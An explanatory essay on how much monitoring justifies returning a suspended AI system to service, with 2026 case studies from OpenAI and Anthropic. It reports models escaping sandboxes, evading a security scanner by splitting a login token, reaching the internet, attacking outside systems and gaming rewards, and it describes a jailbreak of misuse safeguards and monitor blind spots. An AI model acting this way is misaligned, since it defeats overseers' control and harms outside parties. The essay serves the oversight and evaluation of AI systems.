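# Monitoring an AI system returned to service after a serious incident, and how much observation justifies trusting it again

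## What return to service means, and what observation has to show

Return to service means putting a suspended artificial intelligence (AI) system back into use. The system may return fully or partly, with or without a repair, and its operator usually monitors it more closely for a while. AI developers faced this decision several times in 2026. The hard part is deciding how much monitoring, and what kind, justifies trusting the system again.

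The process starts with a serious incident, in which an AI system caused grave harm, came close to causing it, or acted well outside its permissions. This definition is wider than some legal definitions. The EU's AI Act limits the term to an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment (*Article 3*, point 49, European Commission online text). The Future of Life Institute's edition of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that an amending law of July 2026 left the Act's definition unchanged.

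*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of an incident in use and finds that the EU's mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near harm. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, covers some events that precede any harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A company whose definition leaves out near misses will record fewer failures from the same system.

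Suspension stops a system's use, for everyone or for particular users and tasks. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system (the AI Act's category for systems in sensitive uses) to suspend it if the organisation finds reason to think that it may present a risk even when people follow the instructions. The duty applies only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*. Article 3 of the Act defines terms for taking a system out of service and for supplying it for first use, but none for bringing a suspended system back.

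*ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems in continuous compliance with their rules, describes how a suspended system can return to service. The system first works with a human confirming every consequential output, then goes through a trial under full oversight, and regains its authority only after an audit of the cause and the repair. *ARC-2* argues for having such a process because operators who expect every suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide problems instead of correcting them.

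### An invented example

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, to maintain its servers. Each task is one session. In its first 20,000 sessions, the agent has one serious failure, when it deletes a customer database it had no permission to touch. The company suspends the agent, changes it, and returns it to service at 2,000 sessions a day.

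Exposure is the amount of observed use, measured here in sessions, though for a robot it might be measured in hours. The failure rate is the chance that one unit of exposure contains a failure of the kind in question. Before the suspension, the company saw one serious failure in 20,000 sessions, or 0.005%. A single failure gives only a rough estimate of the underlying rate, since an agent several times better or worse could easily have produced the same record. If the old rate were exactly one in 20,000 and nothing had changed, the returned agent would have a serious failure about once every ten days.

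To know whether it does, the company needs monitors. A monitor is any check, automated or human, that reads the agent's outputs or actions and can flag them as possible failures. Sidhu and colleagues describe how providers stack such checks: fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs during use, slower ones go over whatever the fast ones flagged, and periodic reviews of the accumulated logs look for patterns that both missed. The share of real failures that all this catches is its recall. (The AI Act uses the same word for taking a system out of service, which has nothing to do with the statistical sense.)

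The company also needs an audit log, a protected record of what the agent did, which version was running, which safeguards were in place, and who reviewed the agent's actions. Without one, nobody could later tell whether a week of uneventful sessions came from the repaired agent or from a version that engineers had since replaced.

### Three questions in one

Managers who ask whether they can trust the agent again are asking three questions. Has the company found and removed the cause of the failure? Would somebody notice a new failure and stop it? Are serious failures now rare enough? Each question needs its own evidence, and a convincing answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

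Engineers study the cause by investigating why the agent deleted the database, then running replay tests, which put the repaired agent back in the same situation to see what it does. An engineer who retrains the agent the morning after the incident may well improve it but lose the only version that could have reproduced the failure. *Article 73* of the AI Act, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate a serious incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until the provider has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

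Investigators also have to examine more than the agent. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against assigning all responsibility to the component that made the last visible error, because supervision and organisational decisions may have contributed. In the example, somebody gave the agent credentials that worked on a customer database. The survey also recommends that operators validate a correction before the system returns to service.

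*Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents repair broken computer services, shows what a demanding check of a repair looks like. Its checks go beyond inspecting the final configuration by running fresh traffic through the service for a fixed period and measuring throughput, delay and errors. They also restart the service or trigger the fault again to confirm that the repair holds and that the agent kept to its task and left protected data intact. A repair must meet both requirements, which rules out shortcuts such as disabling the traffic. The company in the example could take a similar shortcut by cutting the agent off from all databases. The deletions would stop, but the flaw that led to them would still be there when someone restored access.

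The comparison is limited because the benchmark's faults are in the services and can be triggered on demand, while an AI agent may behave differently on two runs of the same task. One clean replay therefore proves little, and engineers need many, with varied wording and circumstances. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), which deals with agents at shared research laboratories, recommends that operators record the diagnosis, the proposed change, its execution and the verified recovery separately, because a repair command can finish without restoring the service.

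An agent's good behaviour does not show whether anyone would notice its next failure, because that depends on the monitoring. The direct evidence comes from seeded tests, in which staff place known failures among the real sessions and count how many the monitors catch. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists ways that monitors fail, including incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, service interruptions and too many alerts. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents* describes a particularly awkward case, in which an agent keeps working while the channel for observing it has failed. A status page that tracks only whether the agent is running would show no problem.

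Automated checks also miss a good deal in ordinary practice. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in large commercial cloud services for generative AI, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Many of those incidents may be quite unlike an agent exceeding its permissions, so the percentage can't be applied to the example. It does suggest that a company that relies only on automated monitors will miss problems its users could have reported.

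Detecting a failure achieves little if it is too late for anyone to intervene. Deleting a database may take seconds, so a reviewer who reads the day's log each evening would find every deletion too late to prevent it. Evidence that monitoring works therefore has to include how long it takes to flag a failure and how long it then takes to stop it.

People who ask for a track record usually want evidence that failures are rare. That evidence is a count of failures over a known amount of use, corrected for those the monitoring probably missed. Deciding whether failures are rare enough also requires a threshold, which can't be derived from the count. Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and both matter here. One failure in 20,000 sessions might be tolerable if the agent's worst mistake were restarting the wrong test server, but that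 rate is hard to defend if the mistake destroys customers' data.

Strength on one question can go far toward making up for weakness on another when a monitor can block a forbidden action before it takes effect, and tests have shown that it does. The company can then reasonably bring the agent back while it knows little about the failure rate, since most failures would lead only to a blocked command and a review. This reasoning fails where the harm is immediate or where the monitor can't detect the kind of failure that occurs. A proven repair justifies less, because it removes one cause and leaves the rate of all other failures unchanged. A long clean record can build up even if nobody ever found the cause, for instance because the agent goes wrong only during a database migration and the company has not run one since the incident.

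### Thirty quiet days

Suppose the head of operations then reports thirty days without a serious failure. Without the number of sessions the agent handled, the report is worthless as evidence. At 2,000 sessions a day, the agent would have handled 60,000, three times the number in which the original failure occurred. But if the company started cautiously, at 50 sessions a day, the agent would have handled only 1,500, and the old, unrepaired agent would very probably have completed that many without a serious failure too.

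Low recall can make a clean report just as uninformative. If the monitoring catches only one serious failure in five, a month in which the agent failed once would still have a four in five chance of looking quiet. In the extreme case, where the feed from the agent to its monitors broke on the second day, every later day looks quiet whatever the agent does. A clean observation is a unit of exposure in which the monitoring found no failure, though one may still have happened. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* likewise says that an absence of recorded harm from robots may come from limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or luck, so field evidence needs to be read alongside the exposure and the known coverage of the monitoring.

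The sessions also have to resemble the ones the company wants to learn about. If the agent had no database access during the month, it could not have repeated its worst mistake, and the 60,000 sessions are evidence about a more restricted agent than the one the company hopes to restore. Once the head of operations can state the number of sessions, the version, the permissions and the measured recall, they can use the month's clean record to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

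### Warranted trust and felt trust

People can trust the agent before that arithmetic is done, and many will. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in an AI model as perceiving that it can keep a particular contract, a stated or implied expectation about its behaviour, and accepting vulnerability to what it does. The trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so warranted trust would fall if the model were made less trustworthy. If a user relies on a model because its interface looks expensive, their trust is unwarranted, because the same change to the model would not affect it.

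Warranted trust in a system that has returned to service is how much confidence the evidence supports. Felt trust is how much users and managers are willing to rely on the system, which shows in the tasks they hand over and whether they still check the results. Several experiments show how easily the two can differ.

In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that, halfway through, refused a request for help. Half of the players read only that the robot was busy, while the others read that it first had to help someone evacuate the building. Trust fell by a similar amount in both groups, from about 8 to between 4 and 5 on a ten-point scale. By the end it had risen to 7.89 among players given the explanation and 6.21 among the rest, although the game after the refusal was identical for everyone. The explanation was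 true and so justified some extra trust, but the players could not see the evacuation and relied on the robot's statement. The sample was small, and refusing a request is less serious than causing harm.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) comes closer to an incident because the robot failed at its task. It then apologised and displayed a sad face, which recovered 44% of the lost trust in one task and 38% in another, before the robot had done anything to show that it would perform better.

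People do adjust to a system's actual record, but only if somebody tells them how it did. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants matched their reliance to the quality of an assistant's advice only when they received explicit feedback on the right answers. Without it, an assistant that had been wrong on every earlier trial was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Users of a returned agent often lack this feedback too, since most of them never learn whether a session that seemed fine really was.

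Felt trust can also be too low. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites earlier work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on algorithm aversion, the tendency to rely less on an algorithm after seeing it err. Jacovi and colleagues describe both errors as harmful, because people misuse a system they trust more than it merits and fail to use one they trust too little. After a public failure, the company may face both problems at once if managers are eager to restore full service while staff quietly do the agent's work by hand.

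Jacovi and colleagues describe trust that comes from watching behaviour as, in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme. It requires a system that deserves trust and a method of checking that would expose one that did not. To test its own checks, the company can imagine that the old, faulty version of the agent went back into service unannounced for three months. At one failure in 20,000 sessions, it would fail about nine times. If the reports that reach the managers would look the same as they do now, the managers' confidence comes from something other than the agent's reliability.

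## How suspended AI systems have been brought back

Most of the public evidence on how developers bring AI systems back dates from 2026 and concerns OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They mostly suspended internal use, training or testing rather than products on sale. This section covers these suspensions because a model in training or testing can already run code and reach other systems, and most of the incidents below happened at that stage. The company that built the model usually decided when to resume and later wrote the main account of that decision. However, the US government decided on the return of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and regulators played a large part in the older case of Cruise's robotaxis.

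### OpenAI's long-running model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods and that disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI was using it internally, on a limited scale and under monitoring, when it began to act outside its instructions. In one task it was told to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and published its work. In another task it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model worked around it, and its comments to the user showed that it did so deliberately.

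OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. The leak did no evident harm, since it disclosed a better way to train small models, but it shows that suspending a system doesn't retract what the system has already released.

OpenAI then paused internal access to the model. It gave no dates for the pause, but said on 20 July that access had resumed several weeks earlier.

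During the pause, engineers turned the failures into new evaluations. The model had been bad at remembering its instructions over long sessions, so they trained it to do this better. They also gave users better tools for inspecting a session and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.

The evidence for bringing the model back came from a replay test, in which OpenAI ran the model with the new safeguards in "a small set" of the internal environments where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low severity. In the weeks after access resumed, OpenAI observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

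OpenAI published no counts or rates with any of this. "Considerably more" could mean a rise from one action in ten to four in ten, or from five in ten to all of them. The number of replays also matters, because the model does not attempt the same misbehaviour every time and, according to OpenAI, its engineers could not rebuild the environments exactly. A fair measure of the safeguards would count only the runs in which the model tried to misbehave.

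The severity judgements are also hard to assess. OpenAI described three of the missed actions. In one, the model tried without good reason to log in to computing resources belonging to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on a machine, but the command timed out. Both actions were harmless because they failed, and OpenAI did not explain how much that affected their severity grades. An assessor who asked whether the model had acted outside its permissions might well have graded the login attempts as more severe.

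The several weeks without serious circumvention have the same weakness as the thirty quiet days in the invented example, because OpenAI did not publish the number of sessions. OpenAI also kept adjusting the safeguards during that time to interrupt users less often, so the system observed in the last week was not quite the same as the one observed in the first. Access remained limited and internal, which reduced the harm an undetected failure could cause.

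### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI, an internal research model that it did not intend to release drove the attack. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this form of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks.

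The August pause was only partly a response to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). It also had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack, might have cyber capabilities at the level its internal rules define as critical. The pause was therefore also a precaution against what a model might be able to do. A replay test can't settle that concern, because there is no past failure to replay.

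OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how the company resumed work. Engineers first restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely restart. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed further changes. The company required stronger isolation for untrusted code and more barriers between risky workloads and the internet. It had previously concentrated monitoring on the workloads it considered most dangerous, and it extended this monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol.

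Resuming by workload lets harmless work continue while engineers deal with the rest, but it leaves the suspension with no single end date. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research to the new environments first. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff tested models and safeguards at a smaller scale. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra and cyber-related workloads were also still paused. OpenAI later stressed that the pause had not halted all research. The August account sets out the requirements workloads had to meet but gives no test results for the workloads that met them.

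The isolation failed again about a month later, on 20 September. A research model in a training run was supposed to answer a question using a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In August OpenAI had described controls that would prevent a single compromise from opening a route to the internet, but it had only started to introduce them. The September run may have used an environment where they were not fully in place.

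Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff became unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The model only asked a chatbot some questions in that time, but a more destructive model would have had just as long to act.

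OpenAI stopped the affected run and afterwards paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This time it published its conditions for resuming during the pause. It would first confirm that it had closed the gap, then do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI specified this work but not the results it had to achieve. The company also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had already been penalising the behaviour correctly.

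To test its defences, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. In a statement printed by The Tribune, it said the agents had found previously unknown software flaws and faulty configurations that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and restarted training and internal use on 1 October.

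This is better evidence than a quiet period would have been, because the testers looked for failures and found some. According to the statement in The Tribune, the testing found no way for agents to get online that was both trivial to use and hidden from OpenAI's monitors. There could still be a hidden route that is difficult to use, or an easy one that the monitors can detect. An easy, visible route is tolerable only if someone stops the agent promptly, which OpenAI failed to do in September. Press accounts of the restart describe improvements to the shutdown system but give no test results for it.

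OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, which fits a start on 20 September. Most of the suspended work may have been paused for less time, because OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after stopping the first run. Some syndicated reports, including NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, date the breach to 2 September, probably because someone dropped a zero. That date makes the pause seem about four weeks long.

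After the restart, OpenAI continued to bar internet access while training its most advanced models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it told METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, that it had patched the weaknesses they had found in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. By late October, the company's review of past activity had also led it to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Before that review, the record would have shown no problem for an unknown share of those incidents.

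### Anthropic's evaluations and training environments

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the partner's environment allowed it by mistake. They were also running without their usual safeguards against hacking so that testers could measure their capabilities. A few days later the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, in which the model had internet access by design.

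Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes three suspensions. The company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped using the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated setting with tasks and rewards in which a model trains.

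While the evaluations were paused, Anthropic built a classifier, a small AI system that sorts activity into categories, to block attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect. It also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger sandboxes. Outside evaluators had to commit to new rules before they could resume:

- They isolate the test from the internet by default, and verify the isolation before each evaluation.
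- They have the model try to break out of the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and with no internet connection.
- They confirm that the task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for one outside its limits.
- They state in every prompt what the model may and may not touch, and monitor the run in real time so that they can end it.

These rules are more specific than anything OpenAI published about its own workloads, and an evaluator can check most of them before starting. They also directly address the July failures, in which the environment's configuration was almost the only defence.

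Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. In those run with its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It found configuration errors that models had used, though none had compromised systems beyond the sandbox. By 31 August, cyber evaluations and most reinforcement learning had restarted. Some high-risk training environments remained paused until people had reviewed them by hand, and others until a better version of the classifier was ready.

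In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that its first search for past incidents, a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, had left out a set of tests that also had internet access. Those tests included another incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Even a perfectly accurate monitor would have missed it in the first scan, because the scan didn't include the relevant transcripts. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first automated stage passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

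The same assessment reports some of the few behavioural rates either company has published about these incidents. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far the simulation predicts behaviour on real systems, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Even so, 30% is far too high to support a claim that retraining had removed the cause. The case for resuming the tests depends instead on isolation and monitoring.

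Anthropic reported that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Its separate monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat it as having no real stakes. Anthropic has also given METR access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

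An earlier suspension at Anthropic followed a stricter procedure. In April 2026 the company froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Staff had been creating environments faster than they could vet them, and too many had faults that let a model earn its reward by cheating. During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and pass a rebuilt review before it could enter another training run.

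Anthropic has some evidence that these faults matter. When it deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating, the model attacked simulated outside systems and tried to get around monitoring to complete its tasks. The 10% figure covers only what the review found, and Anthropic published no estimate of what the review missed. The company admits that some faulty environments get through, and that human reviewers sometimes left them in training after dismissing correct flags as false alarms. It suspects that such gaps contributed to the incidents it later disclosed.

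In February, Anthropic had used a simpler remedy on an unreleased model, Mythos Preview. After noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards, Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a version saved before the problem appeared. Reverting to an earlier version is attractive when engineers know when a fault began, but they rarely know this after an unexpected incident.

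### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards against misuse and made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

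Unlike the models in the other cases, Fable 5 had stayed within its instructions, but people had asked it for something its safeguards should have refused. Anthropic disputed how serious the result was, reporting that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from attackers, although the company had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. It had objected from the start that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases, as Fortune (2026) reported in June.

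To return Claude Fable 5 to service, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. It also flags more harmless programming requests than before. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the whole fix as a single filter tuned to one technique.

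Over 99% is a precise figure by the standards of these cases, but Anthropic did not say how many attempts it is based on. The figure also applies to only one technique. Attackers who know that it no longer works will look for another, so how often the safeguards fail in future depends on their ingenuity as well as on the model. Anthropic accepts this, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such techniques. It had found no method that unlocked a wide range of harmful behaviour in Fable 5, and it launched a programme for outside researchers to report any they found.

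According to Anthropic, government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, also tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Since that verdict includes the safeguards whose failure led to the suspension, it can't explain why the new version was acceptable and the old one was not. Anthropic observed that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on such findings, and it has begun drafting one with other companies. The standard would score a bypass by how much capability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

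The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change publicly (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Users regained access on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. For almost all of that time, nobody outside the company could use Fable 5, so it could not build a record of incident-free use. The decision to restore it was based on tests and negotiation instead.

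Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, returned only to a group of US organisations approved by the government, AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported. Anthropic continued to negotiate over access for others.

### Cruise's robotaxis

Road-safety regulators had earlier faced the same problem with robotaxis, whose exposure is easy to measure in miles. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide. It recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision.

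Cruise returned in stages. In the spring of 2024 it sent cars back to Phoenix, first with people driving them and then with the software driving and a safety driver at the wheel. This let the company observe the repaired software on real roads with someone able to take over.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety agency, settled a separate matter with Cruise in September 2024 over the company's early crash reports, which had left out the dragging. Under a consent order, Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to report regularly on its operations for two years, which the agency could extend to three. The reports had to cover how many vehicles were operating, how many miles they had driven, and whether a driver was on board.

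Those reports would have given the agency a measure of exposure, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published for a system it returned to service. But the term was set in years, so a few cars could have completed it without driving enough to show much about rare crashes. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed driverless service, so the arrangement was never properly tested.

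### What each case disclosed

The table lists the evidence that supported each return or attempted return, and the information someone outside the company would need to check that evidence.

| Case | Length of suspension | Evidence disclosed | Missing from the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Not stated | Replay in "a small set" of environments; several weeks without serious circumvention | Number of replays and later sessions; share of failures caught |
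| OpenAI, August 2026 | Two weeks for some training; longer for other work | Security and monitoring requirements for restarting | Results of testing against those requirements |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 11 days | Escape attempts by AI agents; repair of the flaws they found | In press accounts, number of attempts and share detected; results of shutdown tests |
| Anthropic's evaluations and training, summer 2026 | From "briefly" to several weeks | Rules for evaluators; searches of past transcripts; later, tests of monitors on the incidents | In the August post, exact dates, number of environments still paused, and the classifier's error rates |
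| Anthropic's April freeze | About a month | Over 10% of environments flagged, and reinstated only once fixed | Total number of environments; share of faulty ones that the review missed |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 days | Over 99% of attempts with the reported technique blocked; government testing | Number of attempts; false-alarm rate; the standard the government applied |
| Cruise | Driverless service never resumed | Staged return with human drivers; regular reports of vehicles and miles | A mileage or crash rate at which the reporting could end |

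## Setting the conditions for return in advance

A company that sets the conditions for return after seeing the system's record will be tempted to accept that record, especially since by then customers are waiting and the engineers believe in their repair. Writing the conditions down while the system is still suspended guards against this, but only if the system can fail them. Almost any record meets the condition "the agent has performed well under enhanced monitoring". If the condition is instead no unauthorised deletions in 200,000 sessions, under monitoring that catches at least 75% of such deletions, the agent fails if a single one is detected.

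A usable set of conditions specifies the failure, the highest rate of it that the company will tolerate, and the confidence with which the record must rule out a higher rate. It also specifies the lowest acceptable recall, the exposure required, the person who decides, and the events that end the trial, which is the period of closely monitored use after the return. Several of these choices depend on one another. If the record shows no failures, the number of sessions required for 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the product of the tolerated rate and the recall. Halving the tolerated rate therefore doubles the length of the trial.

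### Where a tolerated rate comes from

The simplest standard is the failure rate before the incident, which for the server agent was one in 20,000 sessions. This makes sense if the company had already judged that rate acceptable and the incident was the kind of rare failure it had allowed for. Otherwise it is an odd standard, since the company suspended the agent for performing at that level. The estimate is also imprecise, because with only one failure, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 790,000 to one in 3,600.

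Another choice is the error rate of whoever did the work before. Suppose the company's human administrators had made two comparable deletions in 200,000 tasks, or one in 100,000. That rate is easier to defend because customers lived with it. The comparison is fair only if the administrators did similar tasks and their mistakes were recorded as carefully as the agent's. At the same error rate, a higher volume of work also makes deletions more frequent. Administrators who handled 200 tasks a day would have deleted a database about once every 500 days, while an agent with 2,000 sessions a day would do so about every 50 days.

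Expected harm accounts for volume because it is the failure rate multiplied by the exposure and the severity of each failure. At 2,000 sessions a day, the agent handles 730,000 a year. If a deletion costs $500,000 and the company will accept an expected loss of $730,000 a year, it can tolerate one failure in 500,000 sessions. If engineers then change the storage system so that staff can recover a deleted database within an hour, and the cost falls to $50,000, the company can tolerate one failure in 50,000 sessions for the same expected loss.

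The table shows the four bars that result. It assumes a recall of 75%, 95% confidence and no failures found.

| Source of the tolerated rate | Tolerated rate | Failures a year at that rate | Sessions required | Days at 2,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent before the incident | 1 in 20,000 | about 37 | 80,000 | 40 |
| Human administrators | 1 in 100,000 | about 7 | 400,000 | 200 |
| Expected harm, deletion permanent | 1 in 500,000 | about 1.5 | 2,000,000 | 1,000 |
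| Expected harm, deletion recoverable | 1 in 50,000 | about 15 | 200,000 | 100 |

Making deletions recoverable shortens the trial from almost three years to 100 days. When engineers can make a failure less severe, doing so is often quicker than proving that it is very rare.

Expected harm also has weaknesses. A company that counts only its own costs will underestimate a loss that falls mainly on customers. The calculation also treats one ruinous failure as equal to many small ones with the same total harm. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that the calculation fails for existential catastrophe, where the severity seems infinite and even a negligible probability would rule out any use. They describe the principle that British safety regulation uses instead, that a risk should be made "as low as reasonably practicable". The person responsible keeps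 reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Applying this principle produces a reasoned decision but no failure rate, so a clean record alone can't satisfy it.

### Tests built from the incident

Before a trial starts, the company needs to know what caused the incident, so that engineers know which situation to reproduce and which kinds of session to include. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early framework for responding to incidents with advanced AI models, recommends that developers look for the root cause and also ask why their earlier risk assessment missed it. Finding out why may reveal other failures that the assessment overlooked.

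Engineers can then turn the failure into an incident-derived evaluation, a reusable test modelled on what happened. They reconstruct the situation, vary its details, and run the old version to see how often it fails. Without that failure rate, they may not be able to tell whether a repaired agent that passes the test has changed. If the old agent deleted the database in only one replay out of 300, it would have about a 37% chance of getting through 300 replays without a failure. But if it failed in 30 replays out of 100, a repaired agent that gets through 300 has clearly changed. Engineers should also keep some variants out of the agent's training, because an agent can learn the specific cases it trained on.

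How much a passed test shows depends on which variants of the incident it includes. The long-running OpenAI model evaded a security check by splitting a login token into two disguised fragments and reassembling them as the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token. A test for this trick alone would show only whether the model had stopped using it. A broader test would place various kinds of barrier between the model and its goal and count how often the model stopped. OpenAI also recommends that such evaluations match the length and variety of real sessions. It found that better results on tests derived from incidents led to safer behaviour in actual use, though it gave no figures.

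Even a well-designed test covers only the failure that inspired it and similar ones. After 300 clean replays, the company can be 95% confident that the agent fails in fewer than 1% of such situations, but it still doesn't know whether the agent might leak a password or shut down the wrong network. OpenAI draws the same conclusion from its own incident and holds that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. Replays therefore work best as a condition for starting the trial, and evidence about other failures has to come from the agent's ordinary work.

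### A full set for the server agent

Suppose the company makes deletions recoverable and adopts the rate of one in 50,000. While the agent is still suspended, managers sign these conditions:

1. A failure is any session in which the agent deletes, overwrites or locks customer data without permission, or tries to. An attempt that a safeguard blocks still counts.
2. The trial starts once investigators have documented the cause and the repaired agent has completed 300 varied replays of the incident without a failure.
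3. The company tolerates at most one failure in 50,000 sessions, and the record must rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. This rate applies only while staff can recover deleted databases.
4. The monitoring must catch at least 75% of seeded failures before the trial and in every monthly test. If it fails a test, the sessions since the last successful test do not count.
5. The trial covers 200,000 sessions by one version of the agent, with the permissions it will have afterwards. At least 10,000 of them must involve customer databases.
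6. The head of risk decides, in writing. The engineers who repaired the agent and the managers whose budgets depend on it provide evidence but have no vote.
7. The agent passes after 200,000 sessions with no confirmed failure. The first confirmed failure suspends it again. If it has not completed the sessions within 150 days, the trial lapses and a human must approve each of its actions.

If the company decides in advance to count blocked attempts, it avoids arguing after every near miss about whether to grade it as minor because nothing happened. Counting them also keeps the trial focused on the agent's behaviour, which the company wants to learn about even when a safeguard works.

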